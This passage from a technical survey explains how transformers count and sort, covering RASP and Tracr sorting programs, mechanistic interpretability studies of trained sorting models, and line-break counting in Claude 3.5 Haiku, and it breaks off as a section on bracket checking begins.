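The construction is exact because it uses the uniform attention described in the last section, which lets the model compare two running counts without undoing the division. No attention weight has to be close to zero, so the construction avoids the leakage that limits relation-based counting on long inputs. Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales each vector. The construction stores every value with its negative, so recentring changes nothing and rescaling preserves the signs needed for comparisons.

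A C-RASP count cannot directly select the positions whose token matches the current token, because the condition P applies to a single position. To compute a running histogram, a program must use inventory-based counting, which means counting each letter of a known alphabet separately and then choosing the count for the current token.

In the other direction, Yang and Chiang also prove that their logic can express whatever a transformer with fixed-precision numbers computes. With more precision, transformers can compute more. Sälzer, Köcher, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, show that C-RASP captures only linear conditions on counts, such as "more a's than b's", while softmax transformers can also express polynomial ones. One example is whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. Their construction needs no positional information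 or causal attention.

### How a language model counts the characters in a line

Language models learn some counting from ordinary text. In a document with a fixed line width, predicting the next token requires determining whether the next word fits on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

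The researchers first fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream chosen to predict a known quantity. After the second layer, the probe accounted for 98.5 percent of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. A fit this good is expected if the model stores the count as a scalar, a single number along one direction, but it doesn't show that the model does so. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variation.

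Neighbouring counts have similar vectors on the curve. A one-hot code, which Lindner and colleagues' compiler uses, would instead give each of the 150 counts its own dimension, making 41 as different from 42 as from 140. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features (directions that a separate analysis had picked out), each active over a range of counts. One is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three active features together locate a point on the curve.

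Representing counts on a curve makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. An attention head scores pairs of positions with a dot product, so if the count i and the width k were scalars, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the line is nearly full. If i and k are instead represented as points on a circle, the dot product is largest when their angles are equal, and a QK matrix can rotate one set of points so that the peak comes when i is, say, five less than k. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with different offsets, and the combined output of these heads gives the number of characters remaining.

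A flat circle would be too crowded for 150 counts, because neighbours would be 2.4 degrees apart and their vectors would have a dot product of 0.999. The extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which moves nearby counts further apart without making the vectors longer. A scalar could separate the counts only by using a very large range of values.

The model has to build this character count from tokens of different lengths. Several heads in the first layer each attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then begin to spread their attention over the line. Each head's OV matrix turns this attention pattern into an estimate, assuming about four characters per token and correcting for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The line break serves as a reference point, much as the BOS token does in the RASP program. Each head covers a different range, and the sum of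 their outputs produces the curve. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 percent. The result is still an estimate, and probes trained to predict the exact count are typically off by about five characters.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream that encodes the count with its average value for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions worse mainly where the next token was a line break. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the probe, which could have detected a quantity that the model never uses.

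T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a partial replication in open models. Linear probes accounted for 79 percent of the variation in character position in Llama 3.1 8B and 87 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but only 36 percent in GPT-2. In most of the models, three dimensions captured over 90 percent of the variation between the average vectors, and the probes worked best in later layers than they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size did not explain which models could break lines. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent of the line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7 percent. T-Tech attributes this gap to differences in training data.

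The replication is less conclusive about what the curve represents. T-Tech wrapped every line at 150 characters, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to 150, and a probe for one would also find the other. They also did not intervene on the representation.

### Counts that do not reach the answer

A language model can give a wrong count even when a probe can recover the correct count from its residual stream. Several papers from 2026 therefore look for the fault after the counting step. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) places it in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into a score for each possible next token. It reports that the internal count is poorly aligned with the directions the matrix uses to compute those scores, and that changing nine rows of the matrix repairs the failure. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals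 a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) instead describes a routing failure, in which the information does not reach the place where it is needed.

Each of these explanations may be right for different tasks or models, as the title of *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) suggests. The paper cites work on counting the characters in a word, where the correct count appears in early and middle layers but later layers suppress it.

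*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether a readable count affects the answer. In six openly available models, probes could read the number of items at every depth. The researchers then shifted the part of the residual stream that encodes the count, at every item's position and from the middle layers onward. In three models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each one-item shift in the encoded count, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. Changing the count only at the final token, where the model produces its answer, also had little effect, so later layers in these three models must read the count from the items' positions before passing it to the end. The other three models did not respond to the shift, even though probes could read the count in them too.

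## Sorting by counting the smaller elements

A transformer that can count can also sort. If the elements of a sequence are all different, each element's position in the sorted order, counting from 0, is the number of elements smaller than it. In [4, 2, 9, 5], only the 2 is smaller than the 4, so the 4 belongs at position 1. The RASP program by Weiss and colleagues computes this number, the element's rank, for all elements at once and then moves each element to its position. *TracrBench* remarks that this method would be considered inefficient in a conventional language. An ordinary sorting algorithm uses the result of one comparison to choose the next, whereas a RASP selection has to make all its comparisons at once.

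### Rank and move on four elements

In the first step, each position selects every position that holds a smaller element. In the table below, a 1 means that the row's element selects the column's element.

| | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The ranks are the row totals, which `selector_width` computes. In a transformer with a BOS token, the head returns 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 1/3 at the four positions, and the MLP layer turns these into 1, 0, 3 and 2. At the second position, the head attends only to BOS because no input element is smaller than the 2 there.

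Each position now stores the rank of its own element, but no element has moved. Attention can only fetch, so the 4 at position 0 cannot send itself to position 1. Position 1 has to find it. In the second step, each output position therefore selects the element whose rank equals the position's own index:

| | 4 (rank 1) | 2 (rank 0) | 9 (rank 3) | 5 (rank 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
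| position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| position 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every row contains exactly one 1, so `aggregate` averages a single element and returns it unchanged. The program needs two layers because the second head compares ranks that the first layer's MLP has to compute first.

When Weiss and colleagues include the BOS token in the sequence, it occupies index 0, so their program adds 1 to the rank of every other element. Tracr hides the BOS token from the program, so the ranks need no shift.

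The comparison must also be a strict "less than". The program in Lindner and colleagues' main text uses "less than or equal", so each element is included in its own count. The ranks for [4, 2, 9, 5] are then 2, 1, 4 and 3. No element has rank 0 to fill position 0, and the 9 is lost because there is no position 4. The library function that *TracrBench* reproduces uses the strict comparison and sorts correctly, so the printed version looks like a mistake.

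The same routine can sort one sequence, the values, by another, the keys. It computes ranks from the keys and moves the values accordingly. DeepMind (2022) uses it in Tracr's program library to order tokens by frequency. Each token's key is the negative of its count, so the most common token comes first. These keys often repeat, and the program described so far cannot handle repeated keys.

### Breaking ties

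In [2, 4, 1, 2] the ranks are 1, 3, 0 and 1. Position 1 selects both 2s, and position 2 selects nothing. Weiss and colleagues solve this by having each element also select any equal element that comes before it. The full rule for selecting another element is:

*its key is smaller, or (its key is equal and its index is smaller)*

The last 2 now selects the 1 and the first 2, which gives it rank 2. The ranks become 1, 3, 0 and 2, and the output is [1, 2, 2, 4].

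A RASP program can combine selections with "and" and "or", but an attention head has only one score for each pair of positions. For "and", a head can add the scores for the two conditions. A position that meets both conditions then gets a score of 2, and every other position gets at most 1, so if the scores are scaled up enough, softmax puts almost all the attention on the positions with a score of 2. Adding the scores fails for "or", as it did for counting without a BOS token, because a position that meets both conditions takes almost all the attention from positions that meet only one.

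No element is both smaller than another and equal to it, so it might seem that a better choice of scores could rescue the tie rule. A short argument shows that it cannot, provided that the model stores keys and indices in separate dimensions. For a given selecting element, the score of any other position is then a sum of two parts, one that depends on that position's key and one that depends on its index. Consider the 2 at index 2 in two different inputs:

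- In [1, 3, 2, 1], it must attend equally to both 1s. Their keys are the same, so index 0 and index 3 must add the same amount to the score.
- In [2, 3, 2, 2], it must select the 2 at index 0 and ignore the 2 at index 3. Their keys are the same and their indices add the same amount, so the two positions get the same score.

No single head can meet both demands.

Lindner and colleagues prove a more general lemma about combining two selections, A and B, with "or" when they use separate information. All positions that B selects must get equal attention, so differences in the information that A uses must not affect their scores. Because a score is a sum of parts, this also restricts the scores at positions that B does not select, where A alone decides. The order of those scores does not depend on the information that A uses from the selecting position. A can therefore select the same positions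 for every selecting position, or select none for some of them, but it cannot compare two elements. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. The only exceptions are cases where one of the selections is constant, which makes the "or" trivial.

The lemma does not directly cover the tie rule, because both halves of the rule use the keys and the paper does not settle the case where information is shared. The argument with two inputs settles that case for sorting.

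With two heads in the first layer, a transformer can implement the tie rule. One head counts the smaller elements, and the other counts the equal elements that come earlier, which requires only an "and". The two groups never overlap, so the MLP layer can add the counts to get the rank. Weiss and colleagues give their program's size as one head per layer, which assumes that a single head can select both groups at once.

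### Making every key different

The Tracr library removes ties before any comparison takes place. DeepMind adds a small multiple of the index i to each key k:

$$k' = k + \frac{m\,i}{L}$$

where L is the maximum length and m sets the size of the addition. With m = 1 and L = 5, the keys in [2, 4, 1, 2] become 2.0, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6. They are all different, equal elements keep their original order, and the program for unique keys gives the correct ranks 1, 3, 0 and 2.

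The largest amount added to a key must be smaller than the smallest gap between two different keys. The library describes m as the minimum key value, which works if the keys are whole numbers starting at 1 but leads to errors if they start at 2. With m = 2 and L = 5, the keys in [3, 3, 3, 2] become 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 3.2, so the 2 ends up in second place instead of first. The version of the program Lindner and colleagues print in their appendix has a similar fault. It adds the whole index, so the two keys in [2, 1] tie.

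An MLP layer has to compute the new keys before a head can compare them. Every layer in a Tracr model begins with attention, so the first head does nothing, and the compiled sort has three layers instead of two.

The method also needs many dimensions, because Tracr gives each possible value of a key its own dimension. With 100 different keys and 100 positions, k′ can take 10,000 different values. Lindner and colleagues describe a general workaround for combined selections, in which an MLP layer first writes each pair of values as a single category. For sorting, this would need one category for each combination of key and index, and therefore just as many dimensions. Unlike adding a fraction of the index, however, it would not require numerical keys.

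### How many comparisons sorting needs

In the first step of the RASP sort, a head compares every element with every other, which makes 4,950 pairs for 100 elements. An ordinary algorithm can use far fewer comparisons. There are 100! possible orders, and each yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number that remain possible, so the theoretical minimum is log₂(100!), or about 525 comparisons. For n elements, the minimum grows in proportion to n log n.

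Weiss and colleagues apply this bound to "efficient" transformers, which save computation by limiting each head to some of the n² pairs of positions. A standard transformer with a fixed number of heads can run their sorting program, which works for any length and any alphabet. Since sorting takes at least on the order of n log n operations, they conclude that transformers whose heads are limited to that many pairs lose expressive power.

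The bound alone does not support this conclusion. Sorting needs on the order of n log n comparisons, so the bound rules out heads with fewer pairs than that, but not heads with n log n pairs.

A stronger bound follows from the fixed number of layers. Comparisons within one layer happen simultaneously, so none of them can depend on the result of another. According to *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators* (2024), Alon and Azar proved that sorting n elements in d rounds of simultaneous comparisons takes, on average, at least the order of

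$$d\,n^{1+1/d}$$

comparisons. One round needs a number proportional to n², and two rounds need one proportional to n^1.5. For a million elements, n^1.5 is a billion, while n log₂ n is about 20 million. For any fixed number of rounds, the requirement eventually exceeds any multiple of n log n, so the conclusion does hold for transformers of fixed depth that sort by comparing pairs.

This argument depends on the model's depth. *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020) proves that transformers with only on the order of n connections per layer can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function, provided the sequence length is fixed and the number of layers is unlimited. The argument also assumes that information about the elements comes only from comparing them in pairs. An attention head can instead average over the whole sequence, which gives a different way to sort when the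 alphabet is known.

### Why one layer was enough in training

Weiss and colleagues included sorting in the training test described earlier, with an alphabet of 100, small enough that most inputs contained duplicates. Removing a layer had badly hurt the double-histogram models, but it made little difference to sorting:

| Layers | Heads | Vector width | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (predicted) | 1 | 256 | 99.8% |
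| 1 | 1 | 256 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 512 | 99.9% |

The smaller one-layer models made about five times as many errors as the two-layer models, but the wider one-layer models made about half as many as the two-layer models. The second layer is therefore unnecessary for this version of the task. The researchers doubled the number of heads and the width together, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

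The attention patterns of the one-layer models were relatively uniform. The proposed explanation is that the models learned a form of bucket sort, in which a single head counts how often each letter occurs and the model then computes the output at each position separately. This procedure, also known as counting sort, never compares input elements with each other.

Take the input [2, 4, 1, 2] with the alphabet 1 to 4 and a BOS token in front. A head that attends equally to all five positions returns 1/5, 2/5, 0 and 1/5 for the four letters, and 1/5 for BOS. Dividing the letters' shares by the BOS share gives their counts, and adding these up from the smallest letter gives cumulative counts:

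| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cumulative count | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With output positions numbered from 0, position i takes the smallest letter whose cumulative count is greater than i. Position 0 takes the 1. Positions 1 and 2 both take the 2, whose cumulative count is 3, and position 3 takes the 4. The result is [1, 2, 2, 4]. Equal letters are interchangeable, so the procedure needs no rule for ties.

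The residual stream at each position already contains the position's index i, and the head adds the histogram, so the MLP layer has enough information to compute the output. It could, for example, test whether each letter's cumulative count is at most i. At position 3, three letters pass (1, 2 and 3), so the output is the fourth letter. The MLP layer can run these tests in parallel with a few hidden units per letter.

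Without the BOS share, the model could not distinguish "ab" from "aabb", although output position 1 should hold "b" for the first and "a" for the second.

### Why the alphabet has to be bounded

For counting sort, the model needs a list of all possible letters, because the head must keep their counts apart and the MLP layer must have a test for each. Vectors of 256 numbers can give each of the 100 letters used in training its own dimension. In a much larger alphabet the letters' vectors would overlap and distort the counts, as Yehudai and colleagues showed for inventory-based counting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, a study of two-layer sorting models, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) also make one-layer sorting conditional on a large enough embedding.

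Counting sort also reconstructs the output from the list of letters instead of copying elements from the input, so it cannot sort numbers that are not on the list. Nor can it sort values by separate keys, because a histogram of the keys does not record which value belonged to which key. In the rank-and-move sort, by contrast, the second head copies the element itself from the input.

The RASP version of rank-and-move is the same program for every alphabet, but any particular transformer that runs it can handle only a limited number of letters. At each letter, the head must give all smaller letters exactly the same score and the remaining letters lower scores. Subtracting the common score from each row of the score table leaves zeros below the diagonal and negative numbers on it. A table of this shape has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so the QK matrix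 needs at least 99 dimensions to handle 100 letters exactly. Both methods therefore need wider vectors for larger alphabets, at least in their exact forms.

A known alphabet also lets a transformer sort with only about 2n connections across two layers. In the first layer, the BOS position can average over the whole input, and in the second, every other position can read the histogram from BOS. The claim that sparse attention loses the ability to sort therefore depends on the alphabet being unlimited.

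The evidence that the trained one-layer models use counting sort is indirect. Their uniform attention is consistent with counting sort, but Weiss and colleagues report no intervention that would confirm it. Training one-layer models on alphabets much larger than their vector width would be a useful test, since counting sort should then become inaccurate.

One layer is not always enough. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (2022), single-layer models with one or two heads learned that the item [0,0,0] always comes first and [4,4,4] always comes last, but failed to sort the items in the middle. Two-layer models learned the task.

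Weiss and colleagues trained several two-layer models to sort. The best one trained on sorted outputs alone reached 99.96 percent accuracy, but its attention did not match the rank-and-move program. Another, trained with the attention penalty described earlier, had attention patterns close to the program's and reached 99.0 percent accuracy on an alphabet of 52 letters.

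## How trained transformers sort

The RASP sorting program fills every output position at once, so each position needs a rank to find its element. Researchers who train small models to sort often use a different format, in which a causal model receives the list followed by a separator token, SEP, and writes the sorted list one token at a time. At each step, the model needs only the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote, so it doesn't need ranks.

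### Finding the next larger number

For the list [4, 2, 9, 5], the full sequence is 4 2 9 5 SEP 2 4 5 9. The model has four predictions to make:

| Current token | Numbers to choose from | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 4, 2, 9, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 9, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 |

The numbers already written need no special treatment, because none of them is larger than the current token.

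A single attention head can carry out this rule. Suppose the QK matrix gives a score of −g to a number larger than the current token by g, and a very low score to everything else. At the 4, the 5 scores −1 and the 9 scores −5, so softmax gives them 98 and 2 percent of the attention. The OV matrix copies what the head attends to, and the model outputs 5. With a 6 in place of the 9, the split would be 73 to 27. Close numbers are harder to separate, so a model that has to sort them needs scores that fall more steeply as the gap grows.

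In *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023), Callum McDougall posed a public puzzle about a trained model of this kind, with one layer, two heads and no MLP. His solution, in *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023), is the rule above, in which each number attends to the next larger one and copies it, and SEP attends to the smallest. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly had described the same rule earlier that year in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. They found it most clearly in models with one head, while models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

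McDougall's model departs from the simple rule when three numbers x < y < z are close together. The head at x often attends more to z than to y, yet the model still outputs y. This happens because the OV matrix makes attention to a number raise the scores of that number and those slightly below it, and lower the scores of those slightly above it.

To see how this corrects the error, suppose the current token is 10, the list contains 12 and 13, and the head gives them 45 and 55 percent of its attention. Suppose also that each number adds 10 to its own score, 4 to the score of the number just below it and −4 to the score of the number just above it, all multiplied by its share of attention. Then 12 gets 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7, and 13 gets 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 4 = 3.7. The model correctly outputs 12, although someone who looked only at the attention pattern would have predicted 13.

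The model fails on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers, which are rare in random training lists. McDougall also noticed that one of the two heads handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest.

### How two heads come to divide the numbers

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) retrained McDougall's model to see how this division arises. The model sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Its residual stream has 96 dimensions and each head has 48. They trained it on 150,000 lists with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero.

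Because the vocabulary has only 52 tokens, a researcher can inspect everything a head does. Combining the QK matrix with the token vectors gives a 52 × 52 table of the attention score between every pair of tokens. The OV matrix gives a similar table of how attending to each token changes the score of each possible output. Large positive values on the diagonal of the OV table mean that the head copies those tokens.

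Urdshals and Urdshals tracked these tables through training together with two measures of complexity. Circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of the QK and OV tables. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\mathrm{LLC}}$$

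Halving ε divides the volume by 2 to the power of the LLC. A low LLC means that many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, so the solution counts as simpler.

Training went through three stages:

- During roughly the first hundred steps, the model learned to sort. The loss fell steeply and the LLC rose, while circuit rank stayed the same.
- The loss and the LLC then levelled off. Both heads copied numbers, and their ranges overlapped.
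- Finally, the heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, so that each number had one head to copy it. Circuit rank, the LLC and the loss all fell.

Urdshals and Urdshals call the last stage vocabulary-splitting and conclude that it is simpler than having two heads cover the same numbers. Vocabulary-splitting also appeared, less cleanly, without weight decay, which they take as evidence that networks tend towards simpler solutions even without it.

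The link between the division and the falling LLC is less certain. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with one head, which cannot divide the work between heads, so something else must be able to lower it. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, places that fall at around step 1,000, long after the one-head model had reached 100 percent accuracy.

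Circuit rank can be even more misleading. In a model without layer normalisation, it dropped sharply, meaning the tables had become simpler, while the model was sorting only 20 percent of lists correctly.

The tables also help explain why McDougall's model failed on large jumps. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables into regions according to which head copies the current number and which copies the next. The regions furthest from the diagonal matter only for large jumps. Three of these regions occur in the training data, and each makes up less than 0.5% of it. The model's average loss in these three was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the common regions. The model had too few examples of large jumps to learn accurate scores for them.

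### How the training lists shape the heads

Urdshals and Urdshals then trained the same model on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers once sorted, averaging 2.2 instead of 4.7. The heads again began by dividing the numbers between them. But one head's blocks gradually shrank, until it switched to lowering the scores of the numbers it attended to, a behaviour called copy suppression. The other head now copied the whole range. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found copy suppression in GPT-2, an older language model.

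In GPT-2, copy suppression can stop the model from being overconfident. In the sorting model, it seems to increase confidence instead. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and made the predictions less certain. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction helps, and a model that is always right gains from being more confident. The structure also differs, since GPT-2's suppressing heads come after the copying heads and can respond to their output, whereas the sorting model's two heads run in parallel.

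To vary the spread of the gaps while keeping their average almost fixed, the researchers built lists from restricted sets of gaps. With an average gap of 5.0 to 5.2, the outcomes were:

| Variance of the gaps | What the two heads learned |
|---|---|
| 4.9 to 6.8 | One head sorts and the other does almost nothing |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies and the other suppresses |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the numbers between them |

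Their explanation is that uniform gaps make the task easy enough for one head, so weight decay shrinks the other, whereas the second head remains useful when the gaps vary more.

The average and variance of the gaps do not determine the outcome by themselves, however. Lists of ten numbers with a gap average and variance of 2.2 led to copy suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with almost the same values, 2.2 and 2.3, led to one head doing all the sorting. The length of the list or the exact distribution of the gaps must also matter. The thresholds are uncertain too, because the researchers did not systematically test how results vary with the random starting weights.

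The average gap also affects how finely the heads divide the numbers. If the current token is 10 and the list contains 12 and 15, how strongly the head favors 12 over 15 depends on how far the score drops from 12 to 15. Smaller gaps need a steeper drop per step, and the scores can fall more steeply if each block covers fewer numbers. As predicted, models trained on smaller gaps had smaller blocks and steeper scores, and the slope times the average gap stayed roughly constant. Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes directly to test whether that would change which gaps a model sorts best, so the evidence for this part of the explanation is correlational.

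### One task, two learned algorithms

A model may have more layers than sorting requires. Gatmiry and colleagues trained causal transformers with two layers and one head in each, mostly on lists of 16 different numbers. These models had MLP layers but no information about position. All the models they compared sorted such lists perfectly, but only some used the second layer's head. Removing that head either left accuracy at 100 percent or reduced it to almost zero, depending on the starting weights.

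Models that used both heads sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while models with the simpler solution, which relied on the first head alone, generalised less well.

Much of the difference comes from numbers that are close together. If a list contains K different numbers drawn at random from N possibilities, the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N, which is about 6 percent for 16 numbers out of 256 and 50 percent for 128. Longer lists are therefore more crowded. The one-head solutions fail even on short lists of consecutive integers, so crowding alone can make them fail.

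McDougall's model had trouble with large jumps instead. Its training lists each had ten numbers drawn from 51, which makes almost 20 percent of gaps equal to 1, so close numbers were common. In both cases, random lists of the training length were rarely the kind that the model later failed on.

In the models that use both heads, the first mostly handles small gaps and the second larger ones. Without the second head, most of these models were still fully accurate for gaps of 1. To test the roles directly, Gatmiry and colleagues forced a head to attend to a number they chose and checked whether the model then output that number. It nearly always did when they forced the second head. When they forced the first head and measured only its direct effect on the output, the success rate fell as the gap grew.

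At medium gaps, the two heads appear to work together. The first head attends to a number somewhat above the current one, and the second then attends mainly to numbers between those two. When the researchers changed which number the first head attended to, the second head's target usually moved with it and rarely went beyond it. The second head attended to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, and the first did so 86 percent of the time.

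The researchers could also control whether a model learned to use one head or both. With 128 possible numbers and equal starting scales for the two layers, 26 percent of 100 models used both heads. Making the second layer's starting weights 30 percent larger raised this to 100 percent, and making the first layer's 20 percent larger reduced it to zero. The result also depended on how many numbers were possible and how wide the vectors were, because one head is enough when the vectors have room to keep neighbouring numbers apart. Nearly all models used one head when there were 64 possible numbers, and most used both when there were 512. With 256 numbers, every model used both heads when the vectors had a width of 32, and none did at a width of 80.

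Using more layers does not always help on longer inputs. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to output only the smallest number in a list, the one-head solutions generalised better. The two-head solutions performed worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

*Improving Length-Generalization* (2023) trained transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers and, at the same time, to identify the number that follows a given one in sorted order. Adding the second task improved accuracy on lists of 100 numbers, where standard training scored below 1 percent.

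### When numbers repeat

All the models described so far in this section that write out a sorted list were trained without repeated numbers. Repeats break the rule of finding the next larger number, because the next number may equal the current one. Gatmiry and colleagues note that a single attention layer without position information cannot then sort at all. Two sequences show why:

- After 2 2 4 SEP 2 2, the next token should be 4.
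- After 2 2 2 4 SEP 2, it should be 2.

Both sequences contain four 2s, one 4 and one SEP, and both end in a 2. A single layer that cannot detect order receives the same information from both, so it must give the same answer.

Qi and Zhong compared formats with and without repeats at a training bootcamp in January 2023. Their models had one layer, one head, no MLP layer and vectors of 56 numbers, but they had position information. The causal models wrote the sorted list after a separator, as before, while the bidirectional model wrote it in place of the input, as the RASP program does.

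| Attention | Repeats | Random lists sorted correctly | What the head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | 100% | Attends to larger numbers, mostly the closest |
| Bidirectional | Yes | 100% in the first tests | Attends almost equally to most numbers |
| Causal | Yes | 98.6% | Seems to mix the two |

The bidirectional model did not look for the next number. For output position k, counting from 0, it gave each possible answer x approximately the score

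$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\; a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

where the a's are the numbers in the list. As x increases, the last term raises the score by k + 0.5 per step, and every list element already passed lowers it by 1 per step. The score therefore rises until x has passed k + 1 elements, so its peak is at the element that belongs in position k. For [4, 2, 9, 5] and k = 1, the scores at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 3, 3.5, 4, 3.5 and 2. The highest belongs to 4, which is the correct second element. Repeated numbers simply count more than once.

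The head computes this in one step. Through the OV matrix, each number adds a contribution that peaks at its own value and falls on either side. The BOS token adds a contribution that favours larger answers, and later positions attend more to BOS. Softmax turns the sum into an average, which does not change which score is highest because every score is divided by the same amount. Like the counting sort suspected in the one-layer models of Weiss and colleagues, this method uses nearly uniform attention and a known alphabet, but Qi and Zhong traced this one in the weights. Attention is not exactly uniform. The head attends less to the number 9, which hardly affects the result because 9 is the largest possible answer, and the first output position attends more to small numbers.

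The causal model with repeats did worse, although its lists all had the same length and it had access to the numbers it had already written. Qi and Zhong suspected that this access was the problem. Searching for a larger number is easy to start learning but hard to perfect when numbers repeat, and the attention pattern for this search appeared early in training. They therefore trained another causal model whose attention pattern could not depend on the number just written, and it reached 100 percent accuracy. Because the data and the causal mask were unchanged, this is good evidence that the extra information had led the original model to learn the less suitable algorithm.

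### Sorting by swapping neighbours

Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 transformers to sort a list by swapping neighbouring numbers. Each model sees the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, in some order and chooses one pair of neighbours to swap. It then sees the new order and chooses again. Training uses reinforcement learning, so the model is not given the correct swaps. It gets +1 for the swap that completes the sort and −0.001 for every other swap. The models used vectors of 2 to 128 numbers, and each had single-head causal attention, no MLP layer, and information about position.

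The paper uses "world model" to mean an internal representation that captures the essential properties of the model's environment, which here is the order of the numbers. The tokens have no numerical meaning at the start, so the model has to learn from the rewards that 3 comes before 4.

Bhalla and colleagues found that at the last position, the only one that can attend to the whole list, attention values tend to rise with the size of the number. They also found that the model tends to swap the neighbouring numbers whose attention values differ most. For example, if the list is [2, 4, 1, 3] and the attention values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the largest difference is 0.3, between the 4 and the 1. Swapping them gives [2, 1, 4, 3], which is one step closer to sorted.

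Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well a simple description fits them. On lists of six, accuracy levelled off near 100 percent at a width of about 6, but the attention values matched the true order more and more closely up to a width of about 30, where they ranked 87 percent of pairs correctly. On lists of eight, only 37.4 percent of the models wider than 16 reached perfect accuracy. Those at or near perfect accuracy ranked up to 78 percent of pairs correctly on average, compared with 57 percent for the less accurate models.

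The description is incomplete even for the successful models. The swap they chose had the largest difference only about 76 percent of the time, and one of the two largest 92 to 94 percent of the time. A model that always chooses a correct swap must use more than an order that gets 13 percent of pairs wrong. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether altering the attention values would change the chosen swap.

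Their account of the failures is doubtful too. They say narrow models get trapped because they swap the most obviously misordered neighbours without regard to the overall order. But swapping two misordered neighbours always reduces the number of misordered pairs by one. A model that did this every time would sort any list, so the failing models must also be making other swaps.

### Choosing a sorting test

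Researchers testing an interpretability method on sorting have to decide which algorithm the method should find. The rank-based RASP program is a poor reference for McDougall's model because the model never computes ranks, so a method that found no ranks there would be correct.

The task format limits how a model is likely to sort. Writing a list without repeats one token at a time favours searching for the next larger number. A model that writes all positions at once has no previous output to search from, but with a small alphabet it can combine contributions from the whole list. A model rewarded for swapping neighbours only has to detect which neighbours are in the wrong order.

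How tokens represent numbers also matters. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a puzzle about finding the largest number in a list, has two versions. In the first, each number from 0 to 9 has its own token, and the model has one attention layer. In the second, numbers up to 99 take two tokens, one per digit, and the model has two attention layers because it must first combine the digits.

Models trained on the same fully specified task can learn different algorithms, as those of Gatmiry and colleagues show. A test should therefore include several models trained from different starting weights, and removing one head at a time is a quick way to check whether they work alike. The test lists should also include more than random draws. Short lists of consecutive numbers separate the effect of crowding from that of length, and lists with one large jump test scores that the model rarely used in training.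 If the task allows repeats, lists with only two distinct numbers are useful, because Qi and Zhong's bidirectional model made two errors in a million further tests, both on such lists.

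## Checking brackets with running totals and matching

A bracket checker can reuse the running counts from the earlier sections. Those counts are nearly all it needs for one type of bracket, but with several types it must also match each closer to its opener. This matching is more like the second step of sorting, because a head has to locate one particular token.

### One type of bracket

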